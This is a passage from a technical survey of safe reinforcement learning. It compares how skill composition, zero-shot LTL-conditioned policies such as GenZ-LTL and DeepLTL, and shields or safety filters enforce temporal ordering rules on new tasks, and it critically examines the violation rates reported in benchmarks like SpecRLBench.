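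Even where the algebra is exact, it does not preserve a hard constraint. "Axe and not wood" describes only the cell where the run ends, so a route through the wood to the axe satisfies it. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) point out in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that the algebra can handle shortest paths to a goal but not avoidance.

### Skill Machines

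Nangue Tasse and colleagues close this gap by adding a bit to the state for each proposition that a later task might forbid. The bit switches on if the proposition changes its truth value while the skill runs. "Axe, with the wood bit off" is then a condition on the end of the run, so the minimum rule applies to it. The bits must be included during training, and each one doubles the number of states. On a map with 361 cells and nine types of object, tracking all nine types gives 361 × 2⁹, or about 185,000, states.

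A skill machine adds temporal order. It starts from the reward machine for the new formula and computes a value for each edge, ignoring the map. In each machine state, the agent aims for the edge with the highest value and treats the edges with value zero as forbidden. It uses the Boolean rules to build a skill that pursues the chosen edge while avoiding the forbidden ones, and follows that skill until the machine changes state.

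The axe-and-wood task exposes a weakness in this plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the edges out of "start" have these values:

- axe and wood together: 1
- axe alone: 0.9
- wood alone: 0

The agent aims for a cell with both objects, but most of these maps have no such cell. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a task of the same form in an office grid where no cell satisfied both propositions and the agent could not leave one of the coffee cells. The agent failed completely at first, but learned the optimal policy after further training on the task.

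Their theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent can achieve every edge's condition from every state of the environment. Under that assumption, the policy satisfies the task. A designer who knows that no cell holds both objects could delete the impossible edge, and the agent would then aim for the axe alone. If wood surrounds the axe, however, the agent can reach the axe only by crossing wood, which triggers another edge, so "achieve" has to mean achieving the condition without triggering another edge first. The one-sentence printed proof does not discuss this.

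Skills learned with neural networks are only approximately optimal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested such skills in a video game with moving screen images as input, averaging 100 runs for each of four tasks. Returns were close to optimal overall, but on the two hardest tasks, one of which forbids picking up blue squares, small errors in the skills compounded and sometimes caused failures. Because the results are average returns, they do not distinguish broken rules from unfinished tasks.

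### Penalties for the route

Leahy and colleagues use penalties instead of memory. Each ordinary step carries a small penalty, and a step through a labelled region other than the goal carries a penalty C times as large, where C is at least the length of the longest detour the agent might need. With an ordinary penalty of 0.1 and C = 50, each step through another region adds a penalty of 5, the same as 50 ordinary steps. The agent therefore crosses another region only if it has no clear route to the goal.

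One of the two versions, called "minimum-violation", counts all regions equally. If the agent has to choose between one step of wood and two steps of grass, it takes the wood, even when the rule forbids only wood. All three Boolean rules remain exact for this version, but it does not preserve a hard order.

In the "prioritized safety" version, the agent trains a separate "not wood" skill in which the penalty for crossing wood is C² times that for an ordinary step, or 250 in the example, so it chooses to cross grass over wood. But merging two such skills can fail because each value function stores the best route only for its own task, and the best route that avoids both wood and lava may differ from the best route for either skill alone. The merged values can then send the agent back and forth forever. Leahy and colleagues prevent this by allowing only one "not" skill at a time, which may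 cover several objects if the designer trains it in advance. Alternatively, the designer can train extra values for the regions the agent may have to cross, but must know which regions those are.

The proofs assume deterministic outcomes and optimal value functions. Leahy and colleagues write that their policies put reaching the goal first and, where necessary, break safety conditions as little as possible. A hard constraint would instead require refusing the task if every route to the goal broke a safety condition. Their experiments show example routes in three environments, using the best policies from four training runs, but do not include violation rates.

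### Planning around what each skill will cross

*Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) handles avoidance through planning, using minimum-violation skills of the kind described in *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024). The program uses a map to work out which neighbouring region the agent will enter if it runs a given skill. It then searches for a sequence of skills whose regions satisfy the formula. The search leaves out a skill that would cross the wood too early, because the model represents that skill as a move into the wood.

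The method depends on predicting each move correctly. If a skill could lead into several regions and the distances do not determine which, the program deletes that option. In one example, it deletes every use of the skill for "a" from a central region because several neighbouring "a" regions are equally close. The agent may then have no plan for a task it could have completed. Bergeron and colleagues argue in proof sketches that the remaining model is deterministic and that any plan found in it satisfies the formula. Both claims hold only if the learned skills behave exactly as the minimum-violation definition prescribes.

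They compared three approaches on four formulas in the video game and counted "unsafe" symbols, which are objects the agent touched although neither the formula nor the current skill required it.

| Approach | Unsafe symbols, four formulas together |
|---|---|
| Comp-LTL | 0 |
| Comp-LTL with skills from the original algebra | 1 |
| Reward machine, trained on each formula | 3 |

Bergeron and colleagues report that only Comp-LTL satisfied all four formulas. Only one formula, "reach blue and never touch a square", has a safety requirement that a run can violate, and none imposes a hard ordering constraint. On that formula, the reward-machine agent touched a blue square, while the agent with the original skills touched no square but never reached blue. Four runs are also very few. Even if the true violation rate were 20 per cent, all four would be free of violations about 41 per cent of the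 time.

### One direct policy and one safe policy

Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall presented the most recent of these methods, Safe-Comp, at a workshop in May 2026 (*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*). For each goal, they train a direct policy that takes the shortest route and a safe policy that avoids all other labelled regions. The agent follows the direct policy and checks the next state before each move. If that state would break the rule, the agent switches to the safe policy until the danger has passed.

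In one test, an agent in a grid of nine rooms must not enter the top left region before it reaches the top right one. From one starting cell, the combined policy obeyed this rule and took 28 steps. The safe policy alone took 30, and the shortest permitted route takes 25.

The paper's abstract states that the composition never violates safety rules, but the text says this holds only if the environment is deterministic and does not change after training, and if the safe policy is itself safe and free of loops. The last condition can fail when the goal and the forbidden region overlap or touch. The safe policy then learns to stay inside or outside the combined area, not to avoid the forbidden region on the way to the goal. Chen and colleagues advise designers to keep these regions apart. They also compute "and" by adding values instead of taking the minimum, so the rule is no longer exact. An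 action with values 0.9 and 0.1 then beats one with 0.45 and 0.45, although it is nearly useless for the second goal. As evidence, the paper gives example routes but no violation rates.

### Transfer under a limit on expected cost

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) transfers policies between constrained MDPs, where the safety requirement is a limit on an expected total. A successor feature is the discounted total of some feature, such as time spent near people, that a policy is expected to accumulate. If rewards and safety scores are weighted sums of these features, the agent can evaluate an old policy on a new task by multiplying the stored totals by the new task's weights.

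In each state, the agent compares the actions under all its old policies and picks the one with the highest

reward value + λ × safety value,

where the multiplier λ sets the weight of safety. Feng and colleagues estimate λ from the old policies. The estimate assumes that some mixture of those policies already meets the new safety requirement, which fails if every old policy crosses the wood.

Their bound limits how far the transferred policy's combined score for reward and safety can fall below the best policy's. It grows with the difference between the old and new tasks, errors in the value estimates and the error in λ. At a discount factor of 0.95, an error of 0.1 in λ alone adds 4 to the bound. The bound does not limit the safety value separately. With λ = 2, a policy that earns 1 more in reward but misses the safety threshold by 0.5 has the same score as one that just meets the threshold.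 In simulation, the method visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives. This is consistent with a limit on average cost but does not show that any single run obeys an ordering rule.

### Exact, bounded or only observed

For a hard order under a new formula, the methods support claims of different strength.

| Combination | Strongest claim for a hard order | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
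| Contracts | bounded breach probability | exits include the rule, and p holds from every entry state |
| Boolean algebra alone | none | "not" covers only the end of the run |
| Skill Machines | exact | deterministic outcomes, optimal skills, a memory bit for the forbidden object, achievable edges |
| Prioritized safety | exact within one stage | deterministic outcomes, optimal skills, a safe route, limits on "not" skills |
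| Comp-LTL | exact | skills enter exactly the regions the model predicts |
| Safe-Comp | exact | deterministic outcomes, a sound safe policy, separate regions |
| Successor features | none for single runs | the limit applies to an expected total |

The exact claims apply to small, fully solved problems. A neural network trained on images does not meet the optimality condition, so the only evidence in that case is a few runs, most of which involved no hard ordering constraint. Contracts allow for imperfect skills because they include the failure rate in the calculation.

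A designer could combine the two approaches by building a skill with the Boolean rules and then measuring a contract for it. As with LTL-Transfer's rollouts, about 300 runs from the intended starting states without a breach would support a breach rate below 1 per cent. The agent would need no further training, but it would have to attempt the new task about 300 times somewhere a breach does no harm.

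## Experiments on policies given formulas they were not trained on

Contracts, skill matching and Boolean rules all give some reason, before the agent moves, to expect it to obey a new ordering rule. A larger family of methods relies on generalisation instead. Researchers train a single policy that takes a formula, or part of one, as input, using many sampled formulas, and then test it on others. These methods do not check the trained policy against the new formula, so the evidence is the number of test runs that broke the rule.

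### What the policy receives

On a map where no cell holds both wood and an axe, five methods turn the earlier task, F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), into different inputs.

| Method | Input at the start of the task |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the syntax tree of the remaining formula |
| RAD-embeddings | a list of numbers that represents the whole automaton |
| GCRL-LTL | the next goal on a path through the automaton, here the axe |
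| DeepLTL | the whole sequence: "reach axe, avoid wood", then "reach wood" |
| GenZ-LTL | only the current step: "reach axe, avoid wood" |

LTL2Action encodes the formula's syntax tree with a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours. The network has to learn the meaning of the operators from reward alone.

RAD-embeddings, by Beyazit Yalcinkaya and colleagues, does part of this work earlier by first training a network to encode finite automata drawn from a fixed distribution, then training a policy that takes the encoding as input. These automata cannot represent tasks that never end, such as patrolling.

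The remaining methods split the task into steps. GCRL-LTL, by Wenjie Qiu and colleagues, trains a policy to reach single goals and searches the automaton for a good order to pursue them in. DeepLTL, by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate, lists the paths to acceptance, writes each as a sequence of things to reach and avoid, and follows the sequence with the highest learned value. According to Guo and colleagues, both use a threshold to rule out risky actions, and the right threshold may differ between formulas.

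*One Subgoal at a Time* introduced GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy one reach-avoid subgoal at a time. Each subgoal consists of one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid until then. The label to reach moves the automaton along a path to acceptance, and the labels to avoid would move it off every such path. The policy gets a new subgoal when the automaton changes state.

Where the sensors allow it, GenZ-LTL also removes the names of the objects from the policy's input. A robot with a separate distance sensor for each colour normally receives one set of readings per colour. GenZ-LTL gives the policy only two sets, the distances to the region the robot should reach and the distances to the nearest region it should avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then give the policy the same input if the regions are in the same places. A new formula becomes a series of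 familiar problems, and the policy mainly has to generalise to new layouts.

### "Avoid" as a limit on the worst moment

The usual reward in this family is 1 for reaching the right region and −1 for entering a forbidden one, so a policy must trade safety against speed, as in the earlier example of the short path and the detour. With the discount factor of 0.998 that researchers use in one common test environment, an optimal policy takes a 50-step detour only if the risk of entering a forbidden region on the short route is more than about 5 per cent.

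GenZ-LTL separates the two aims. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a subgoal and nothing otherwise. A second signal, h, is 1 when the agent is in a region it should avoid and −1 when it is not. A reachability value summarises the worst moment still to come under policy π:

V_h(s) = max(h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …), starting from s₀ = s.

V_h is −1 if the agent never enters a forbidden region and 1 if it does, whether it stays for one step or a hundred. This suits a hard constraint, where only the first violation matters.

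GenZ-LTL's training objective is to maximize reward subject to V_h ≤ 0 in states from which some policy can stay out of the forbidden regions, and to minimize V_h in all other states. Because it is unknown which states are which, the algorithm approximates this objective with a multiplier λ(s), an adjustable penalty that a neural network computes for each state. PPO-LTL instead adjusts its penalty to keep an average within a set limit.

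GenZ-LTL makes unsafe actions less likely, but it can't block them as a shield or a safety filter from control engineering can. Its policy is learned, and no program checks an action before the agent takes it. V_h is also a network's estimate, based on the states and subgoals seen in training.

Chance weakens the condition itself. Suppose that the agent enters a forbidden region with probability p. A network fitted to the average of the two outcomes learns

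p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is below zero for every p under one half. Where outcomes are random, V_h ≤ 0 can therefore hold for a policy that often breaks the rule. The measured rates are far lower than that, partly because a breach ends the training episode and costs the agent any later reward.

When several subgoals are available, the agent picks the one that maximizes the reward value minus λ(s)V_h. If it has not completed the subgoal after a set time, it tries another. This timeout helps with the problem that occurred in Skill Machines when the preferred edge required two objects in one cell. The agent can keep avoiding the forbidden regions during the failed attempt, so giving up does not by itself break the rule.

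### Sixteen formulas, seven of them unbreakable

*One Subgoal at a Time* compares the five methods on 16 formulas in two simulated worlds. LetterWorld is a seven-by-seven grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells. In ZoneEnv, a small robot drives among coloured regions on a walled plane. Each episode has a new layout, so the agent, unlike the one in LTL-Transfer, cannot rely on routes measured in advance.

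One of the formulas, F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)), has the same form as the axe-and-wood task. The robot must visit blue, but not before green, and must visit yellow after green. LTL2Action broke this formula in 18 per cent of runs, RAD-embeddings in 8, DeepLTL in 4, GCRL-LTL in 3 and GenZ-LTL in 1. LTL2Action succeeded in 13 per cent of runs, and the others in 88 to 99 per cent.

The averages over all 16 formulas are less informative about safety, because seven are liveness properties, which no finite run can violate. For example, under F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d, an agent that touches b too early can go back to a and try again. Yet GCRL-LTL's reported violation rates on these seven are as high as 15 per cent, so the count probably includes runs that violated a subgoal but not the formula itself.

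On the nine formulas that a run can break, the rates were as follows:

| Method | Lowest violation rate | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 2% | 49% |
| GCRL-LTL | 0% | 14% |
| RAD-embeddings | 0% | 17% |
| DeepLTL | 1% | 12% |
| GenZ-LTL | 0% | 2% |

GenZ-LTL did worse with a four-legged robot, whose joints are harder to control. Its violation rate rose to 8 per cent on one formula and 9 per cent on another, though DeepLTL's rate was 39 per cent on both.

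How actions are chosen during testing also affects the results. A trained policy assigns a probability to each action, and the test program can either always take the most probable action or sample from these probabilities. In LetterWorld, sampling raised both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate. Randomness can free an agent from a loop, but it can also move the agent onto a forbidden letter.

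### SpecRLBench

In April 2026 Guo and three colleagues, who also developed GenZ-LTL, published SpecRLBench, a benchmark with 19 variants of its environments. These environments include a letter grid ("Letter"), the coloured regions ("Zone") and a robot arm that has to reach some regions of space while avoiding others ("Arm"). They trained each of the five methods five times with different random seeds, for 15 million steps each time, and then ran each trained policy 100 times.

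The tests use five familiar formulas and five unfamiliar ones in each environment. The familiar formulas come from the distribution that the researchers sampled in training. The unfamiliar ones come from outside it and are longer. A typical example from Zone requires the robot to

- avoid yellow and magenta until it reaches blue,
- then avoid yellow until it reaches green,
- then reach magenta, and from there avoid green until it reaches yellow,
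- and finally return to blue.

Each run satisfies the formula, violates it, or reaches the time limit (1,000 steps in Zone) without doing either. The table gives the share of each outcome in Zone.

| Method | Familiar: success | Familiar: violation | Familiar: neither | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: violation | Unfamiliar: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
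| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 9% | 6% | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 6% | 2% | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 9% | 7% | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 1% | 96% | 1% | 3% |

The "neither" column matters because a stalled agent cannot break the later parts of a rule. On unfamiliar formulas, LTL2Action broke the rule in 40 per cent of all runs. Among runs that ended in success or violation, it broke the rule in about 91 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for DeepLTL and about 1 per cent for GenZ-LTL.

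The next table shows how the rates changed from familiar to unfamiliar formulas in the other two environments.

| Method | Letter: violation | Letter: success | Arm: violation | Arm: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 13% → 23% | 59% → 1% | 13% → 53% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 7% → 10% | 76% → 66% | 10% → 17% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 8% → 11% | 91% → 79% | 1% → 2% | 96% → 75% |
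| DeepLTL | 3% → 3% | 83% → 70% | 1% → 2% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 0% → 0% | 98% → 94% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

Violations did not consistently increase on unfamiliar formulas, although Guo and colleagues describe a consistent decline in performance, with fewer successes and more violations. GenZ-LTL's violation rate did not rise in any environment, and DeepLTL's did not rise in Letter. DeepLTL's rate rose from 9 to 13 per cent in Zone, but that increase is smaller than the reported spread between training runs, which was 5 points on familiar formulas and 8 on unfamiliar ones. LTL2Action's results varied even more, with a spread of 32 points around its rate of 40 per cent.

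Longer tasks may explain much of the increase. GenZ-LTL needed about 250 steps to complete a familiar task in Zone and about 500 for an unfamiliar one. If DeepLTL had a 9 per cent risk of breaking the rule in each half of a task twice as long, it would break it in about 17 per cent of runs, more than the 13 per cent observed. To separate the effect of new formulas from that of longer tasks, an experiment would need unfamiliar formulas that take as many steps to complete as the familiar ones.

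Length alone does not explain the fall in LTL2Action's success rate. If the policy had satisfied each half of a longer formula 58 per cent of the time, it would have satisfied the whole formula about 34 per cent of the time, but its success rate was 4 per cent. It had apparently learned little that carried over to the new syntax trees.

#### From these formulas to the next one

Such a count measures the violation rate for the sampled formulas under the tested conditions. If none of 500 independent runs breaks a rule, the true violation rate is below about 0.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The published rates are given to two decimal places, so 0.00 could also mean two violations in 500 runs.

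For a new formula, the relevant sample is the five formulas, not the 500 runs. If someone drew five formulas at random from a large collection and found the policy safe on all of them, the policy could still be unsafe on up to 45 per cent of the collection, at the same confidence level. More runs of the same five formulas would not reduce that figure. SpecRLBench uses a fixed list instead of a random draw, so even this weak inference does not strictly apply. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that there may be harder formulas on which current methods fail.

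There is also reason to expect GenZ-LTL to generalise better than five formulas alone can show, because a new formula built from familiar subgoals gives the policy the kind of problems it was trained on. This argument covers only the policy's input, however. The policy can still make a mistake on any particular layout, and a long formula gives it more chances to make one.

The benchmark takes its labels directly from the simulator, even when the policy sees only camera images, so the results reflect errors in how the policy interprets an image but not errors in the labelling function. Guo and colleagues found that success fell and violations rose when they replaced distance readings with images, limited the agent's view or let the regions move.

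### Endless tasks

A patrol never finishes, so its success rate is zero by definition. Guo and colleagues instead count violations and, in runs without violations, visits to accepting states. Each Zone task permanently bans some colours, as in G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

| Endless task in Zone | GCRL-LTL violations | DeepLTL violations | GenZ-LTL violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response: each visit to one region requires a later visit to another | 44% | 32% | 5% |
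| Recurrence: keep returning to two regions | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Persistence: reach a region and stay there | 23% | 17% | 4% |

GenZ-LTL also made more progress on the first two tasks, averaging about 55 visits to accepting states in runs without a violation, compared with about 44 for DeepLTL and 30 for GCRL-LTL.

The agents have much more time to make a mistake in these tests. In the similar tests in *One Subgoal at a Time*, episodes last ten times as long as in training, or 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. If the risk per step stays constant, an agent that breaks the ban in 5 per cent of such runs will break it in about 40 per cent of runs ten times longer. A violation rate for an endless task therefore has little meaning without the length of the run.

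These figures also come from ordering rules such as "no yellow before blue", which no longer apply once the robot reaches blue. A ban on yellow applies for as long as the robot runs, so a method that is adequate for short ordering rules may still be unsuitable for a permanent ban.

### More steps, more regions and more agents

To separate some sources of difficulty, Guo and colleagues vary the number of steps in a task and the number of letters the agent has to avoid at each step. In tasks with a safety rule, the success rate falls as either number grows. With more letters to avoid, the violation rate rises substantially for every method except GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL keeps the lowest violation rate, but its success rate also falls.

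In ZoneEnv, enlarging the forbidden regions or adding more of them leaves less free space, and *One Subgoal at a Time* reports that all methods did worse after either change. Adding colours mattered much less. With four, six, eight and ten colours, GenZ-LTL's violation rate stayed between 2 and 3 per cent and its success rate between 91 and 96 per cent. This fits its design, because the policy does not receive the names of the colours. The result also depends on every new colour having the same kind of sensor. A rule about speed or heading would need inputs that the policy has never had.

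The same paper includes the layout in which the chained axe and wood policies failed. The researchers placed the forbidden region between the robot and its goal, so a direct route would always break the rule. GenZ-LTL had fewer violations than DeepLTL in this layout, even in a version that kept the names of the colours.

In the tests with several agents, Guo and colleagues ran policies trained for a single robot on two robots at once. A central program tracked the shared formula and gave each robot its part. When the two had separate tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and broke the formula in 6 per cent, compared with 63 per cent and 19 per cent for DeepLTL.

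Tasks that required both robots to be in regions of the same colour at the same time produced fewer violations, but also fewer successes. GenZ-LTL violated these formulas in 1 per cent of runs and ended 30 per cent without a result, while DeepLTL violated them in 2 per cent and ended 47 per cent without a result. Many runs stalled because the robots had no way to coordinate their arrival, which partly explains the low violation rate.

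The same limitation would affect an ordering rule that spans two agents, such as "robot 2 may not enter the store before robot 1 has left the dock". Robot 2 would have to wait, but its policy receives no information about robot 1's progress. The tests also did not account for collisions between the robots.

### Tests by another group

The same people designed GenZ-LTL and the benchmark it leads, so results from other researchers deserve extra weight. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* provides such results, but it also introduces its own method, StructLTL. StructLTL describes each step as a short Boolean formula and lets the policy take later steps into account. Two of its authors created DeepLTL.

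In a modified version of ZoneEnv, all green regions disappear once the agent enters a purple one, so an agent that still needs green must not go to purple first. On five ordinary tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of runs, which supports the earlier results. On three tasks that required looking ahead, its success rate dropped to between 49 and 65 per cent, while StructLTL reached 92 to 94 per cent and DeepLTL 78 to 89 per cent.

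GenZ-LTL's way of merging sensor readings does not work in the second environment, a warehouse where an agent carries crates and vases. In one task there, once the agent has picked up a crate, it must not put it down before reaching region B. Without the merged readings, GenZ-LTL completed this task in 6 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent for DeepLTL and 95 per cent for StructLTL. GenZ-LTL did best on another warehouse task, completing it in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for StructLTL.

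The paper plots violation rates over the course of training and describes StructLTL's as generally lower than the other methods'. The success table does not show how many of GenZ-LTL's failures were violations. An agent that has made the green regions disappear may fail without a violation because it has no way to finish.

### Methods that report only success

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its paths before the agent can move. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this practical limit with SemLTL, a method that builds automaton states only as the agent reaches them. Each state carries the formula that still has to hold, and SemLTL turns this formula into numbers that show the effect of each possible label.

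One of these numbers comes from a measure called trueness. To compute it, a program replaces each temporal part of a formula with a true-or-false variable and finds the share of combinations that make the formula true. For example, F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe) becomes "x and y", which is true in one case out of four, so its trueness is 0.25. Touching the axe leaves F wood, with a trueness of 0.5. Touching the wood first leaves "false", with a trueness of 0. The policy receives the change in trueness, +0.25 for the axe and −0.25 for the wood, so it does not have to work out the meaning of "until" from the syntax tree.

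The measure is only approximate, since the contradictory formula F wood ∧ G ¬wood also has a trueness of 0.25.

Abate and colleagues report success rates and visits to accepting states but no violation rates. A run that breaks the formula cannot succeed, so the violation rate can be no higher than the share of runs that did not succeed. SemLTL succeeded in 93 per cent of runs on F red ∧ (¬red U (green ∧ F orange)), another formula of the axe-and-wood kind, so it broke the rule in at most 7 per cent. On a set of much larger formulas with one colour to avoid throughout, it succeeded in 79 per cent of runs, so its violation rate was at most 21 per cent.

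The amount of training can matter a lot, and the poor results in SpecRLBench probably do not show the best that the older methods can do. Abate and colleagues trained LTL2Action and DeepLTL for 300 million steps, 20 times as many as Guo and colleagues, and gave them five times as long to finish a task. They tested the policies in a version of ZoneEnv with eight colours, on formulas that offered a choice between three sequences of reach-avoid steps. LTL2Action succeeded in 66 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 98 per cent, so at most 2 per cent of DeepLTL's runs ended in a violation. The formulas and maps also differ between the two studies, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

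#### Training for one formula at a time

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains a policy on a single formula, with a constraint on the worst moment. Its method, ACQL, does not aim at zero-shot reuse, so the results give an idea of what such a constraint can achieve when the policy does not have to generalise to new formulas.

ACQL learns one value for reward and another for safety. The safety value estimates the lowest future value of a signal that is positive when the agent is safe and negative when it breaks the rule. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest reward value among those whose safety value is above zero. This method resembles a shield that offers a list of allowed actions, but the list comes from a network's estimates rather than from a model of the environment.

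Discounting would make the safety value misleading. Suppose that the signal is 1 while the agent is safe and −1 at a breach. With a safety discount factor γ, a certain breach k steps ahead gives a value of

1 − 2γᵏ.

At γ = 0.99, this is positive from 69 steps onwards, so the agent would treat a breach that is certain to happen 69 steps later as safe. ACQL avoids this by moving γ towards 1 during training. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if the environment has finitely many states and actions. But the limit applies to an expected value, so in a random environment many safe runs can offset a few breaches, as in GenZ-LTL.

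One test task required the robot to stay out of a region until it reached the first goal, then go to a second goal. ACQL succeeded in 60 per cent of runs with a simulated point robot, 97.5 per cent with a quadcopter and 87.5 per cent with a four-legged robot. The 60 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 54.8 points over five training runs, exactly what would result if three of the trained policies always succeeded and two never did. An older method with separate skills and a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step never completed the task with any robot.

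Manganaris and colleagues also replaced the limit on the worst moment with the usual limit on total cost. Success on tasks with a safety rule fell from 75 to 5 per cent. They do not report violation rates separately, so some of the failures may be unfinished tasks.

They then trained a robot arm to visit three points inside a cabinet in a fixed order without touching the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 17 per cent. They also ran it on a real arm.

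## What theory says a shield guarantees for any policy behind it

The violation rates in SpecRLBench apply only to the policies and formulas tested, so a new policy needs new tests. But a shield's guarantee does not depend on the policy. In the earlier icy-grid example, the shield blocks the move east from A1 until the agent has the axe, whether the moves come from a well-trained policy, a chain of skills learned elsewhere or a program that picks moves at random.

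Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the agent's choice and returns the choice that the system carries out. Applying a shield to a policy π therefore gives a new policy, T(π). Their soundness condition, strong safety, requires T(π) to be safe for every policy π. Because this condition covers every policy and does not involve the reward or the training method, changing the policy or the reward cannot invalidate the guarantee.

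A shield that never lets the agent move can satisfy this definition. Heck and colleagues therefore add strong permissiveness, which requires the shield to leave every safe policy unchanged. If "safe" means the probability of a breach is zero, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues meets both requirements.

### The premises

The guarantee depends on five assumptions, and changing the task can make any of them false: the safety formula stays the same, the model covers everything the environment can do, the labels are correct, the run starts in a winning state, and the shield's memory holds the right events.

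A shield's automaton records only the information needed to check its own formula. A shield for "no wood before the axe" therefore does not prevent violations of a new rule such as "no axe before the water".

A new task can also change the dynamics. Suppose the agent now carries a leaking bucket, and the spilled water makes B3 slippery, so that a move from there may send the agent one cell north. The shield still permits the move east from B3, but that move may now end in A3, where every further move may end on the wood. Even if the dynamics stay the same, the model may be wrong about a cell that the old policy never visited, and that error does no harm until some policy goes there.

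Under an ordering rule, a false detection is more dangerous than a missed one. If the detector misses the axe, the shield keeps blocking and the agent only loses time. If the detector labels a broom as the axe, the automaton moves to its "free" state and the shield blocks nothing for the rest of the run.

The starting state becomes a problem when the rule is introduced with the new task. Nothing kept the agent out of A3 during the old task, and if someone switches the shield on while the agent is there without the axe, no move is certain to avoid the wood. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, outside the largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe forever, no policy that chooses actions based only on the current state can avoid failure with certainty.

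One remedy is for the rule itself to require a return to a good starting state. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce rules with deadlines in every training episode. They list returning to a chosen initial state between episodes as one use of their method.

### Carrying the memory over or resetting it

A shield for an ordering rule must track what has already happened. When one task ends and the next begins, the designer can carry over the automaton's state or reset it to its initial state. The table shows what each option permits at the start of the second task.

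| Rule | Event in the first task | Memory carried over | Memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wood before the axe | The agent reached the axe | Wood allowed | Wood blocked until the agent reaches the axe again |
| No message after reading the file | The program read the file | Message blocked | Message allowed |

A reset loosens the "after" rule and defeats it, because the program still holds what it read before the reset. It also makes the "before" rule stricter, which can cause an immediate formal violation. For example, an agent that has just finished the axe-and-wood task is standing on the wood in A4. If the new trace begins with that cell, the automaton reads "wood" without "axe" and goes straight to "failed".

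Carrying the memory over is wrong for rules that should apply afresh each time. "Do not touch a patient before washing your hands" has to start again with every patient, and a robot whose automaton stays in "free" after the first wash may go through the whole ward. The formula alone does not settle the matter, because it does not specify when step 0 occurs. A designer can write the restart into the formula, as in

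G(new → (¬wood W axe)),

where "→" means "implies" and the proposition "new" is true at the first step of each task. One automaton can then run without a reset for as long as the agent does.

Clocks have the same problem as event records. Yüksel and colleagues evaluate their formula from time 0 of every episode. Suppose the rule requires a visit to the charger at least every 60 seconds, and an episode ends 50 seconds after the last visit. The clock then resets to zero and allows the robot another 60 seconds, so the robot can satisfy the rule in both episodes and still go 110 seconds without visiting the charger.

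To enforce rules about speed and acceleration, a shield needs a record of recent positions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, define the order of such a rule as the highest derivative in it, so speed has order 1 and acceleration has order 2. They prove that a shield for a rule of order k must in general store k past states, and they give an algorithm that stores no more than that. If the history is too short to compute the derivative, the rule counts as satisfied. For example, suppose a car with a limit on braking is moving five cells per step when the shield's memory is reset. The shield then has no earlier position from which to compute the deceleration, so the car can stop dead in the next step.

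One bit of memory may be enough for an ordering rule, but no fixed window of recent states can replace it, because the agent may have reached the axe before the window began.

### What a perfect filter costs

Oh and colleagues prove that a shield need not reduce an agent's performance in the long run, although people who train agents often expect it to because it takes options away. They work with safety filters, which act directly on the system's states instead of on a finite abstraction.

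In their setting, the agent must avoid a set of failure states with probability 1. Let Ω* be the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent can stay forever, however the random transitions turn out. Ω* corresponds to a shield's winning region. An action is safe in state s if every possible next state lies in Ω*. An ordering rule fits this setting if the state includes the automaton's state, because any state in which the automaton has "failed" can then count as a failure state.

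A filter φ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect, or least restrictive, if two conditions hold in every state of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

Now treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes a and the world responds to φ(s, a). The theorem has three parts:

1. Whatever policies a learning algorithm produces during training, the run never leaves Ω*.
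2. An algorithm that converges on discounted decision problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
3. A policy whose value is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is, when executed through the same filter, within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The assumptions are that Ω* is not empty, that every training episode starts in it, that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. The spaces involved must also meet some technical conditions. The algorithm's own requirements, such as enough exploration, must hold in the filtered environment too.

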